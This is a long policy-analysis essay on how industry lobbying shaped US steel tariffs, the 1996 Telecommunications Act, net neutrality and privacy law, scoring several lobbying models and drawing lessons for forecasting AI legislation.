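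Foreign factories that used American metal could previously sell certain derivative goods to the US tariff-free, but those goods now face a 10% rate, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Metals Market Shake Up*. The procedure for adding products to the tariffs ended in April, as The National Law Review noted, but additions continued. In August the Commerce Department asked industry for comments on 14 more products, including brass instruments, welding equipment and trailers, which could face tariffs of up to 25%, according to 설 (2026), in *트럼프, 금속 파생 제품까지 관세 확대⋯14개 품목 추가 검토*. Law360's *US Sets Rules For Mexico, Canada Metal Tariff Discount* describes the department's rules for a Canadian and Mexican discount that depends on a product's US content. In mid-November the 50% rate was still in place, and an analyst at S&P Global expected it to last at least eight more months, according to Silva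 Santos (2026), in *Mexico Steel Tariffs Seen Lasting 8+ Months*.

### Adding users to the model

Gawande and Krishna (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over US Trade Policy*, put companies that buy inputs into the protection-for-sale model. In the earlier notation, their formula is

t / (1 + t) = [(I − O) − α(1 − U)] / (a + α) × (z / e)

U is the amount of the product that other manufacturers use, as a share of domestic output, and O is the part of U that manufacturers with lobbies use. When both are zero, the formula is the same as before.

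The organised industry in the earlier example, with *a* = 50, α = 0.3, z = 5 and e = 1.5, had a tariff of 4.9%. If organised manufacturers use 60% of its output, the tariff drops to 1.9%. If the same manufacturers have no lobby, it rises to 6.2%, because lobby members now buy less of the product as consumers and so have less reason to want it cheap. If organised manufacturers use all of the output, the tariff is zero whatever the values of *a* and α. The lobbies then cancel out, however small their share of the population, because they include everyone who would pay for the tariff. Steel is closer to this case than most products.

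A government that changes its policies in return for small contributions could therefore still end up with free trade, and an economist who overlooked the users' lobbying would conclude that the government cared only about welfare. Gawande and Krishna hoped that this would explain the implausibly large estimates of *a*. They used data on 407 US manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1983, and measured protection and political organisation much as Goldberg and Maggi had. They took the links between makers and users from the US government's 1982 input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

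Their coefficients imply these weights on welfare:

| Industries counted as organised | *a*, ignoring users' lobbying | *a*, counting users' lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15% by contributions | about 240 | about 125 |
| Top 25% | about 370 | about 275 |
| Top 50% | about 700 | about 515 |

Counting users lowers the weight by a quarter to a half, but it is still much too high to believe. The estimates also imply that 90% to 99% of Americans belong to a lobby, an implausible result that the earlier studies also produced.

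Gawande and Krishna estimated the effects of makers and users separately and found that users' lobbying was 1.7 to 3.8 times as strong as makers', although the model treats the two as equally strong. They cited the car industry's part in the steel dispute as anecdotal support. Import surges could distort this estimate, as they could the earlier ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* (Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, 2012) later extended the study to more than 40 countries. In its data, other sectors use about half of manufacturing output as an input. Protection again followed the pattern the model predicts, and this time accounting for users substantially changed the estimated weights that governments place on welfare.

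### Splits inside one industry

The 2002 dispute over slabs divided steelmakers from each other. Kim's *Political Cleavages within Industry* (2017) showed that US tariffs in general vary widely within industries. In 2008, 79% of the variance in tariff rates across products was within industries when these were defined broadly, and 62% under the narrowest definition. In 1989, the shares were 63% and 31%. Kim attributes the increase to the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that ended in 1994, where governments bargained product by product. Some of the increase reflects the farm and textile products that the talks brought in, and a few very high tariffs can account for most of the variance.

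Kim's explanation depends on how easily customers can replace one company's product with another's. In his model, two domestic firms compete with foreign ones, only the more productive domestic firm exports, and its exports face the same tariff abroad that foreign firms face at home. If all the products are perfect substitutes, a tariff increase of one unit raises each domestic firm's home sales by a quarter of a unit and cuts the exporter's foreign sales by three quarters of a unit. If the products are so different that they don't compete at all, the increase adds nothing to home sales and cuts exports by half a unit. The firm that doesn't export then has no reason to want a tariff. The exporter still wants lower tariffs, and since the tariff on its product affects no other firm, it can't leave the lobbying to others.

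To test this, Kim collected the lobbying reports of all publicly traded US manufacturers. More productive firms were more likely to lobby, and the link was stronger where products were more differentiated (coefficient 0.160, standard error 0.040). Highly differentiated products also had lower tariffs. US lobbying reports don't have to state which side a company took, so Kim partly inferred that these firms lobbied for lower tariffs.

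Osgood (2017), in *The Breakdown of Industrial Opposition to Trade*, instead recorded the public positions of firms and trade associations in about 400 industries on fifteen US trade agreements, and classed each industry as in favour, opposed, divided or silent. Industries with differentiated products were about 9 percentage points more likely to be divided than industries with uniform ones, and 12 points more likely for the agreements with Korea and Australia. Both estimates control for market concentration and the resources of trade associations.

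The result depends on how one measures differentiation. Osgood started from a standard classification and recoded 87 industries by hand. When he instead used a statistical estimate of how readily buyers substitute one variety for another, the 9-point difference shrank to about 1.5, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Industries whose associations had large budgets were also 27 points more likely to be divided than those with typical budgets, perhaps because an industry without money doesn't get its disagreements on the record. He classed steel mills as only moderately differentiated, and industries in that category were 2 to 3 points more likely to be divided than those making uniform products. That fits the broad agreement among steelmakers on the tariff itself.

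Large firms don't always favour openness. *Globalizing the Supply Chain* (Osgood 2018) found that firms and associations supported trade agreements mainly because they invested abroad or bought inputs there, while export opportunities and import competition mattered less. *The Charmed Life of Superstar Exporters*, a survey of Costa Rican companies, found that the largest exporters were the strongest supporters of openness and dominated lobbying on trade. But *Firms, Trade Policy, and Special Interest Institutions*, by Cha and Osgood, argues that the biggest firms favour openness only in industries that trade in both directions or produce partly abroad. In other industries, they join smaller firms in asking for protection. As the paper predicts, its data on 19 million combinations of product, country and year show that looser campaign-finance rules go with lower trade barriers in the first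 kind of industry and higher barriers in the second. American steelmakers sell mostly at home, so it isn't surprising that the biggest of them led the campaign for tariffs.

### Scoring the predictions

The table scores the tariff separately from its exemptions. An observer could have known in advance that each steelmaker had far more at stake than a typical user, so the table treats steelmakers as the stronger lobby. Users as a group may well have had more to lose.

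| Decision | Stronger-lobby | Cancelling-lobbies | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff imposed, 2002 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tariff lifted, 2003 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Tariff imposed in 2018 and later raised | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Early exclusion requests that Nucor or US Steel opposed | Right | Inapplicable | Right |
| Exclusion process abolished, 2025 | Right | Right | Wrong |

The cancelling-lobbies scores depend on what the president wanted. Bush had campaigned as a free trader, so the 2002 tariff counts against the prediction and its removal counts for it, though someone who looked at voters in steel states could reverse both scores. Trump had called for tariffs for decades, so the prediction was right in 2018 and 2025 almost by default. I left out the April 2026 exemptions because there is no clear record of who asked for each one.

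A forecast of deadlock does badly here because the president could impose the tariff without Congress, so organised opponents had no bill to block. Once the 2018 tariff was in place, deadlock made it harder for steel users to remove, because ending it required either the president's consent or an act of Congress.

The existing-practice prediction doesn't apply directly, because a tariff doesn't require a practice that firms might already follow. The exclusions suggest a related rule, that a carve-out gets through easily when the other side loses nothing by it, as with the uncontested requests. A forecaster could apply the same test to an AI bill by asking whether supporters of an audit duty lose anything if a particular group of firms is exempt.

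How long an exemption lasts also depends on who can remove it. Steel users had an exclusion process for nearly seven years and lost it through a single order. Chip export controls, which rely on licences, leave officials similar discretion. A revenue threshold in an AI statute should last longer, because removing it would take another bill.

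## The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the net neutrality dispute

Steel users had little to offer steelmakers in return for cheaper steel, so they usually got exemptions at most. American local and long-distance telephone companies were better placed to bargain in the 1990s because each group held a market that the other wanted to enter. In 1996 Congress passed a law that opened both markets. Ten years later, some of the same companies were fighting internet firms over net neutrality, the rule that network owners must treat all traffic alike. Congress has never passed a law on net neutrality.

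### What each segment wanted

Until 1984, AT&T ran most of the country's local telephone networks and carried most of its long-distance calls. It settled an antitrust case in 1982 by agreeing to give up the local networks, which became seven regional Bell companies. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Telecommunications Competition and Deregulation Act of 1995* (1995), the settlement barred the Bells from selling long-distance service because officials feared the companies would use their local monopolies against competitors. A federal judge, Harold Greene, enforced the ban.

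AT&T, MCI and Sprint, the main long-distance carriers, had to pay local companies to start and finish nearly every call, and most states allowed only one local company in each area. The carriers wanted access to the local networks so that they could sell local service, and the Bells wanted to sell long distance.

Cable companies mainly wanted an end to the price limits Congress had imposed in 1992. They also hoped to sell telephone service, while telephone companies hoped to sell television, which a 1984 law barred them from doing in their own regions. Broadcasters wanted to offer new services over their frequencies but disagreed about who should own stations. At a committee hearing in March 1995, a Fox executive asked for deregulation, while the association of NBC's affiliated stations asked Congress to keep the limit on how many stations a network could own.

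### Why the 1994 bill died

The House passed two telecommunications bills in June 1994 (Bradley, 1994, *Washington Hotline*). A Senate committee approved its own bill by 18 to 2 in August, but the sponsor, Ernest Hollings, withdrew it six weeks later. Education Week's *Measure Insuring Schools Access to 'Information Highway' Dies* (1994) reports that he blamed heavy lobbying by the Bells and other telephone companies. RCR Wireless' *D.C. Notebook* names Ameritech, U S West and BellSouth as the firmest opponents.

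Hollings also blamed Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, who had demanded a less regulatory bill. Dole (1994) replied in *Telecommunications Policy* that governors and mayors opposed the bill too, and that the House and Senate versions differed in more than 250 places. Congress was about to adjourn, so a few determined opponents could stop the bill by delaying it. RCR Wireless' *Hollings Pulls Telecom Bill's Plug, Puts Blame on Bellcos and Dole* (1994) called the long-distance carriers the year's winners because Greene's ban stayed in place.

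That advantage soon looked less secure. Republicans won both chambers in November, and their leaders wanted more deregulation. Several Bells had asked Greene to lift the ban. New York, California and Illinois had begun to open local networks to competitors, and federal courts had ruled against the ban on telephone companies selling television. Long-distance carriers could no longer count on keeping the Bells out of their market, and the Bells couldn't count on keeping their local monopolies.

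The Bells and the long-distance carriers were about equally well funded. *Impact of the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, from Essential Guide to Telecommunications, reports that the Bells donated $2.3 million to campaigns in the six months before passage, and the three largest long-distance carriers donated $2.1 million. In February 1996 the House passed the final bill by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5.

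### The exchange

Combining two measures in one bill could win support from both the Bells and the long-distance carriers, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that a duty to share local networks would cost the Bells $30 billion and be worth $35 billion to the carriers. Permission for the Bells to sell long-distance service would be worth $40 billion to them and cost the carriers $30 billion. The Bells would fight a bill with only the duty, and the carriers would fight one with only the permission. A bill with both would leave the Bells $10 billion better off and the carriers $5 billion better off.

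Each provision in this example has supporters who gain more than its opponents lose, so the single decision-maker in the protection-for-sale model would adopt either one on its own. Congress had to combine the two in one bill because each side could block a bill it disliked.

Section 251 of the act requires an established local company to connect competitors to its network at any technically feasible point, sell them its services at wholesale prices, and lease them individual parts of the network, such as lines and switches. Rural companies are exempt until a state regulator decides otherwise, and companies with less than 2% of the nation's lines can ask for relief.

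Under Section 271, a Bell that wanted to sell long-distance service had to apply state by state to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It had to complete a checklist of steps to open its network, and normally to show that a competitor was already serving local customers, mostly over the competitor's own equipment. The FCC also had to find that the Bell's entry was in the public interest. Senator Byron Dorgan had proposed requiring the Justice Department's approval as well, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Consideration of S. 652* (1995). The final act only required the FCC to give the department's view substantial weight.

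The long-distance carriers accepted a temporary restriction. For up to three years, the largest of them couldn't package their own long-distance service with local service bought wholesale from a Bell, unless that Bell had already entered long distance. The Bells had to open their networks before they could sell long-distance service in their home regions, so the carriers didn't have to trust them to do it later.

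### From the Senate text to the act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1996), the report of the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills, presents the Senate's text and the final text side by side.

| Provision | Senate text, 1995 | Final act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sharing | Covers local companies that the FCC finds to have market power | Covers all established local companies, with relief for rural and small ones | Kept |
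| Conditions for selling long distance | Checklist, separate subsidiary, public interest finding | The same, plus a test for local competition | Kept |
| Separate subsidiary for the Bells' long-distance business | No end date, though the FCC may grant exceptions | Ends three years after entry, unless the FCC extends it | Weakened |
| Relief from cable price limits | Only prices well above the national average are unreasonable | Limits on packages above the basic one end in March 1999 | Kept and extended |

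The subsidiary requirement was meant to stop a Bell from favouring its own long-distance business. The House wanted it to end 18 months after the act became law and the Senate set no end date, so the negotiators could compromise on how long it lasted. They had no similar room for compromise on whether the Bells could sell long distance at all.

The industry was hardly divided over cable prices. The telephone companies' trade association supported relief for cable from price limits. The opposition at the committee's hearing came from the Consumer Federation of America, whose witness said that the limits had lowered prices. Cable companies ended up with more relief than the Senate had offered them.

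Burglar alarm companies also did well. The committee's bill would have let the Bells into the alarm business once they could sell long distance, but the final act made most of them wait five years. The Bells were far richer, but there were more than 13,000 alarm companies, with about 130,000 workers, and they had one narrow request. A forecast based only on the two sides' money would have been wrong about this provision.

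### How network sharing lost its force

When the FCC decided which parts of a network local companies must lease out, Congress required it to consider whether access to proprietary parts was "necessary" and whether a lack of access would "impair" a competitor's ability to offer service. Congress didn't define either word.

In August 1996 the FCC listed seven parts of its network that every established local phone company had to lease to competitors. It treated almost any increase in a competitor's costs as impairment. It also based lease prices on what an efficient new network would cost, which was usually less than the local companies had paid for theirs. The local companies and many state regulators sued.

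In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the FCC could write rules for local telephone competition but threw out its list of the network parts that incumbents had to lease to competitors. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a company whose annual profit falls from 100% of its investment to 99% earns less, but its ability to offer the service is not impaired. The court upheld the FCC's pricing method in *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. FCC* (2002), but a federal appeals court rejected the agency's revised lists in 2002 and 2004.

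The sharing duty had some effect while the lawsuits went on. According to a U.S. Senate hearing record, the number of competing local carriers rose from 94 in 1996 to 355 in 1998. But in 2005 the FCC ended the duty to lease switches for home customers, and most competitors could no longer serve homes entirely over leased equipment at regulated prices.

By then the Bells could sell long distance in their home regions, which was their half of the exchange. The FCC first allowed this in New York in December 1999, and by the end of 2003 it had done so in every state they served. AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers in 2004. SBC, a Bell company, bought it the following year, and Verizon, another Bell, bought MCI soon afterwards. The wording of the duty to share networks in section 251 hadn't changed.

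Jonathan Nuechterlein, a lawyer at the FCC when the act passed, doubts that the vagueness was an accident. In the essay collection *Reflecting on twenty years under the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, he recalls that on almost every major dispute the text gave both sides about equally good arguments. This let legislators tell each opposing group that they had protected its interests, and blame someone else if a court later disagreed. Michael O'Rielly, a congressional aide in 1996 and later an FCC commissioner, also writes that Congress used vague language to reach agreement. Both men are judging motives years later, but their accounts match what happened to the word "impair".

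Forecasts of a provision's practical effect therefore need one more step:

P(provision binds in ten years) = P(provision becomes law) × P(it still binds, given that it became law)

Vague wording can make a duty more likely to become law but less likely to last. If a vague duty has a 60% chance of becoming law and, once enacted, a 40% chance of lasting, it has a 24% chance of binding companies in ten years. A precise version with a 30% chance of becoming law and a 90% chance of lasting would have a 27% chance.

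Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the act passed, makes a similar distinction in *Ten years under the 1996 Telecommunications Act* (2006) between direct commands and general goals that Congress leaves to regulators. His example of a direct command is the provision that let companies buy up radio stations, which they quickly did. Congress also set a precise limit for television, raising the share of households that one owner's stations could reach from 25% to 35%. When the FCC tried to raise the limit to 45% in 2003, Congress set it at 39%.

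### Net neutrality

Net neutrality became a dispute over two definitions in the 1996 act. A "telecommunications service" carries a customer's information without changing it, and the FCC can regulate its provider much like a telephone company. An "information service" stores, processes or retrieves information, and the FCC has much less power over it. Congress said little about broadband, so the FCC had to decide which definition applied.

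Network owners such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon wanted lighter regulation. Google, Netflix and other internet companies wanted rules to stop network owners from blocking their services, slowing them down or charging for faster delivery. In 2015 a Democratic majority at the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted such rules. A Republican majority repealed them in 2017, and a Democratic one restored them in 2024.

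Congress considered several net neutrality measures but enacted none. The House rejected a net neutrality amendment in 2006. In 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to reverse the FCC's repeal, but the House didn't take up the measure. In 2019 the House passed a bill to restore the rules, but the Senate didn't take it up.

On January 2, 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the 2024 rules. It held that broadband is an information service, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. Courts had previously accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which allowed the FCC to change its reading. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Advocates of the rules decided in 2025 not to appeal.

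The law firm Perkins Coie concluded that new federal rules would need clear authority from Congress, which it thought unlikely in the near term. It also concluded that state laws in California and Washington still applied. Those laws are still in dispute. According to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*, California has told the federal government that it will accept $1.8 billion for broadband but doesn't think it has to stop enforcing its net neutrality law.

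### Why only one dispute ended in a law

The Bells and the long-distance carriers could each open a market that the other wanted to enter. In the net neutrality dispute, internet companies had no comparable market to offer network owners. If a network owner charges a video service $1 billion for faster delivery, the owner gains roughly what the service loses, so one side clearly loses whether a bill allows or bans the charge.

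California passed its net neutrality law in 2018, and network owners wanted Congress to override state laws of this kind. Congress could have done so in return for federal net neutrality rules, much as some members now propose to override state AI laws in return for federal safety rules. It hasn't, so the possibility of such a trade is evidently not enough to get a federal law passed.

The companies' prospects without a deal also differed in the two cases. By 1995 both telephone segments had reason to fear that judges and state regulators would change the rules anyway. In the net neutrality dispute, whichever side had just lost could wait for the next president to appoint a new FCC majority, and waiting did it little harm. The 2025 ruling took that option away from supporters of the rules, but it also gave network owners the federal policy they wanted, so state laws are now the owners' main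 reason to negotiate.

Party politics is another possible explanation. Telecommunications reform had large majorities in both parties, while the parties opposed each other on net neutrality from early on. Two disputes aren't enough to separate the effect of party politics from that of the companies' bargaining positions.

### Scoring the predictions

| Decision | Stronger-lobby | Cancelling-lobbies | Deadlock | Existing-practice |
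|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network sharing, 1994 bill | Inapplicable | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Network sharing, 1996 act | Inapplicable | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Long-distance entry, 1996 act | Inapplicable | Right | Wrong | Inapplicable |
| Separate subsidiary, 1996 act | Inapplicable | Right | Wrong | Inapplicable |
| Ban on blocking websites, in Congress | Inapplicable | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

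The stronger-lobby prediction doesn't apply to any part of this case because neither side was clearly stronger beforehand. The cancelling-lobbies scores are based on the assumptions that most officials wanted more competition in telephone service, as the committee votes suggest, and that most voters wanted net neutrality. A University of Maryland survey in 2017 found that 83% of respondents opposed repealing the rules after hearing arguments from both sides. The existing-practice prediction was wrong about the ban on blocking because Congress passed no law, even though the large network owners said they already didn't block lawful websites.

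The deadlock scores for 1996 depend on whether the Bells count as opponents of network sharing. The table counts them as opponents because they would have fought the duty by itself, but they accepted it as part of the exchange. If the table treated them as accepting it, the final bill would have no major organised opponent, and the prediction would not apply. A forecaster in 1995 who treated each provision separately would have expected a repeat of 1994.

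## US privacy law: the right to sue and the override of state law

In 1996 the Bells and the long-distance carriers each gave up a protected market to enter another. Members of Congress have spent years trying to arrange a similar trade over privacy, in which companies would get a federal law that overrides the varying state laws (preemption) and consumers would get the right to sue companies that break it (a private right of action). Congress hasn't passed such a bill. More than twenty states have passed general privacy laws, and nearly all of them leave enforcement to officials.

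### California's act of 2018

CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?* reports that California legislators let a privacy bill stall in 2017 under pressure from tech companies. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, then spent $3.2 million on a ballot measure to put a privacy law directly to voters. The law would have allowed people to sue companies for $1,000 per violation.

A 2014 state law lets sponsors withdraw a measure if legislators act instead, and the San Mateo Daily Journal gives the 2018 deadline as June 28. *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature?*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the negotiations. Two legislators, Bob Hertzberg and Ed Chau, took the measure's text to companies and asked what they could accept and what would make them walk away. Mactaggart dealt only with the legislators, marking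 up the drafts they sent him. He recalled industry people telling him that they didn't mind most of his measure but hated the right to sue.

Mactaggart and his two partners gave up most of that right, so the final act lets people sue only over data breaches. The act also gave companies 30 days to fix a violation, as the law firm Metaverse Law noted, and no longer counted sharing data with another company for commercial purposes as a sale. The legislature passed it by votes of 36 to 0 and 69 to 0.

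The companies accepted a law they would normally have fought because the alternative was now a ballot measure instead of no law. Suppose they expected the measure to cost them $10 billion and gave it a 70% chance of passing. Fighting it would have an expected cost of $7 billion plus campaign spending, so they would prefer an act costing $5 billion. The measure would also have been hard to amend, since changes needed a two-thirds vote in both houses.

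Mary Stone Ross, who drafted the measure with Mactaggart, voted against withdrawing it. She said that during the talks "we had the hammer of the initiative", and now it was gone. In 2019 legislators considered bills that would have weakened the act, according to the findings in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020). Voters passed that 2020 measure, Mactaggart's second, and it created a state privacy agency, but he didn't use it to restore the general right to sue.

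### Which companies backed which template

Most later state laws follow a design that software companies helped to promote. Under it, consumers can see and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and only the state attorney general can sue. Legislators in Washington State developed the design from 2019 with Microsoft's support, but it failed to pass there four years in a row, largely because members of the state House wanted individuals to be able to sue. Virginia passed a version in 2021, and Reuters reported that year that Amazon had drafted it.

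Advertising companies objected to bills that went beyond this design. In 2022 they opposed a Florida bill with a right to sue (4As' *Joint Ad Trade Letter on Florida HB 9*). The bill passed the state House but died in the Senate. That year they also opposed a Nebraska bill to adopt a model law from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to copy (4As' *Letter in Opposition to LB 1188, the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act*). Nebraska later passed a law much closer to Virginia's.

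Data brokers, which sell information about people they have no dealings with, mainly wanted exemptions for data that credit-reporting law already covers, and usually got them. Most small businesses fell below the laws' thresholds. California's act covers a company only if it has more than $25 million in revenue, handles data on at least 100,000 people, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data.

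States did impose some duties that companies opposed. Maryland lets companies collect only the sensitive data strictly necessary for the service a customer has requested. In 2023 California passed a law letting people delete their records from every registered data broker with one request, despite opposition from brokers and advertisers. The right to sue met broader opposition and hardly spread. Vermont's legislature passed a limited version in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and the state Senate didn't override the veto.

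### Illinois, the exception

Illinois has had a broad right to sue since 2008, but only for biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. A company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint had gone bankrupt, and legislators worried about who would buy its records. They required written consent before collection and let people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation, or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Few companies used such data then, and banks were exempt, so hardly anyone lobbied against the bill.

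The costs came much later. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over face recognition in photographs. In 2023 the court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, the hamburger chain being sued, had estimated that this would expose it to more than $17 billion in damages.

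Legislators responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery. An employee who clocked in by fingerprint twice a day for 250 days could previously have claimed up to $500,000 for negligence and can now claim $1,000. But legislators kept the right to sue, which companies had tried for years to narrow. Once such a right exists, deadlock also helps its supporters, because the right stays in force.

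### The federal bill of 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest to trading a right to sue for an override of state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would have let people sue in federal court starting two years after enactment, provided they first notified a federal or state official. It would have overridden state laws on the subjects it covered, but preserved 16 categories of state law and several named statutes, including the Illinois biometric law.

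No industry segment asked for the right to sue, though some were more willing to accept it than others. In a letter published by SIIA, three trade groups for software and internet companies, including SIIA, said that if there had to be such a right, it should cover only substantial and specific harm to individuals. In return, they wanted federal law to override state law without gaps. The US Chamber of Commerce rejected any such right in *Chamber of Commerce letter opposing a private right of action*. Biometric Update's *Shifting differences among businesses on proposed federal data privacy bill* reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, praised the bill. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so limits on data use threaten it less than they threaten advertisers.

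Retailers objected more specifically that the bill would put lighter duties on their suppliers of software, payment and internet services than on them. The National Retail Federation's *4 ways to strengthen the American Data Privacy Protection Act* warned that this would leave shops to face the lawsuits. In *Markup of H.R. 8152, the “American Data Privacy and Protection Act”* (2022), a coalition of retailers, restaurants and hotels thanked the committee for protecting customer loyalty programmes and for working on stronger duties for suppliers, but still called the bill unworkable for its members.

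Advertisers got less from the committee's text, which banned advertising based on what people do across different websites even though the main advertising associations objected (MediaPost's *Bill That Would Outlaw Behavioral Advertising Advances To House Floor*). Broadcasters and digital publishers seemed more open to a federal draft with limits of this kind, according to 4As' *Are targeted ads free speech facing limits?*.

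In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 to 2. It never got a floor vote.

### Why the 53 to 2 vote predicted so little

The vote measured support among people who had already bargained over the text. The only two no votes came from Californians, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. Five other Californians voted yes, but the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) reported that one of them, Doris Matsui, said she wouldn't support the bill on the floor without changes. Eshoo had proposed letting states pass stronger laws. The chairman, Frank Pallone, opposed this because Republicans might have withdrawn their support.

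The people who could stop the bill were outside the committee. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, decided what reached the floor, and she said the bill shouldn't override California's law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee that would take it up, complained of "major enforcement holes". The 1994 telecommunications bill had failed in much the same way.

Lopsided committee votes are also common among bills that fail, since a chair has little reason to hold a vote that would go badly. Suppose 10% of the bills that committees approve become law, and that the votes were lopsided for 90% of those and 80% of the rest. A lopsided vote then raises the chance of enactment from 10% to only about 11%. A statement from a Speaker or a Senate chair is much more useful to a forecaster.

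### The bills of 2024 and 2026

Cantwell wrote the next bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee. It exempted small businesses, but the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council still joined retailers, advertisers, insurers and data companies in signing the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FINAL APRA COALITION LETTER* (2024). The letter objected that the bill created more than ten new grounds for private suits and only weakly preempted state law. California's privacy agency wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws (MediaPost's *Congress Urged To Revise Privacy Proposal, Completely Override State Laws*). Civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination. In June 2024 McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee's vote minutes before it was due to start,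 after House Republican leaders made clear they opposed the bill, partly because of the right to sue.

In 2025 the committee's Republicans formed a working group with no Democrats. Its bill, the SECURE Data Act, appeared in April 2026. It contains no right to sue and overrides any state law that "relates to" its provisions. More than fifty business associations, including the Chamber and the main software, advertising, retail and telecom groups, welcomed it in Business Roundtable's *Business Associations Welcome Federal Data Privacy Legislation*.

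Sixteen state attorneys general and two state agencies opposed it in their *SECURE Data Act Letter* (2026), warning that courts read "relates to" very broadly. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication, an advertising group, thought in *The SECURE Data Act* that courts might read this bill's preemption narrowly because it doesn't state that Congress intends to displace state law. A forecaster would have to estimate separately how much state law the clause would override, as with the vague wording of the 1996 act.

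Democrats opposed the bill at a June hearing, and two Republicans questioned its rules on consent (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). By late September, an IAPP expert called the chance of a general privacy law before the end of the year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). A narrower bill on children's privacy and safety passed the House in June, after changes meant to address Democrats' concerns about state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). Key senators had already rejected it as too weak on tech companies (Law360, *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*).

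| Law or bill | Positions of the segments | Right to sue | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric act, 2008 | Little organised opposition | Kept, with damages cut in 2024 | Not applicable |
| California act, 2018 | All against suits | Weakened to cover data breaches only | Not applicable |
| Virginia, 2021, and most later states | Software firms for this template; all against suits | Not in the law | Not applicable |
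| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Software firms would accept narrow suits for firm preemption; retailers against suits; advertisers against tracking limits | In the last text; no floor vote | In the last text, with many exceptions; no floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Software firms for full preemption; retailers, advertisers and data firms against the bill | In the last text; committee vote cancelled | In the last text, with exceptions; committee vote cancelled |
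| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | All in favour | Never in the text | Broad; no committee vote by late September |

### Do large companies gain from strict rules?

The theory of raising rivals' costs suggests that large companies would support strict privacy law. The National Taxpayers Union (2022), which lobbies against regulation, made a similar point when it told the House that large companies had coped with the GDPR while smaller ones closed.

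There is fairly good evidence that the law hurt small companies more. Johnson and colleagues, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began in May 2018. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both effects had faded by the end of the year. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new apps entering it.

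A larger share doesn't have to mean a larger profit, and Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell overall. Regulators have also fined the biggest companies the most. Ireland's regulator, for example, fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

The US record suggests that large companies distinguish between largely fixed costs, such as a compliance department or an outside audit, and liability to customers, which grows with the number of customers. At $100 per person affected by a violation, a company with 50,000 users could owe $5 million and one with 100 million users could owe $10 billion. This may be why large companies came to accept people's rights to see and delete their data but kept opposing a private right to sue. A right to sue in an AI bill would likewise be most expensive for the developers with the most users.

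### Scoring the predictions

| Provision | Stronger-lobby | Cancelling-lobbies | Deadlock | Existing-practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue, California act, 2018 | Right | Inapplicable | Wrong | Inapplicable |
| Right to sue, federal bills, 2022 and 2024 | Right | Inapplicable | Right | Inapplicable |
| Preemption, federal bills, 2022 and 2024 | Wrong | Inapplicable | Right | Inapplicable |
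| Ban on cross-site advertising, 2022 bill | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

The cancelling-lobbies prediction doesn't apply to most rows because every segment of the industry agreed on the two main provisions, opposing the right to sue and supporting preemption. The existing-practice prediction doesn't fit either provision well, since neither requires companies to do something they might already do. It does apply to the browser signals people can use to tell every website that they don't want their data sold. The attorneys general say that companies have widely adopted these signals and that twelve states require companies to honour them, yet the SECURE Data Act orders only a study. If the bill passes in that form, it will count against the prediction.

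The prediction of deadlock was correct for every federal provision because Congress passed nothing, but a forecaster who knew only that most bills fail would have done as well. In California the prediction was wrong because the ballot measure meant that blocking the bill wouldn't preserve existing law.

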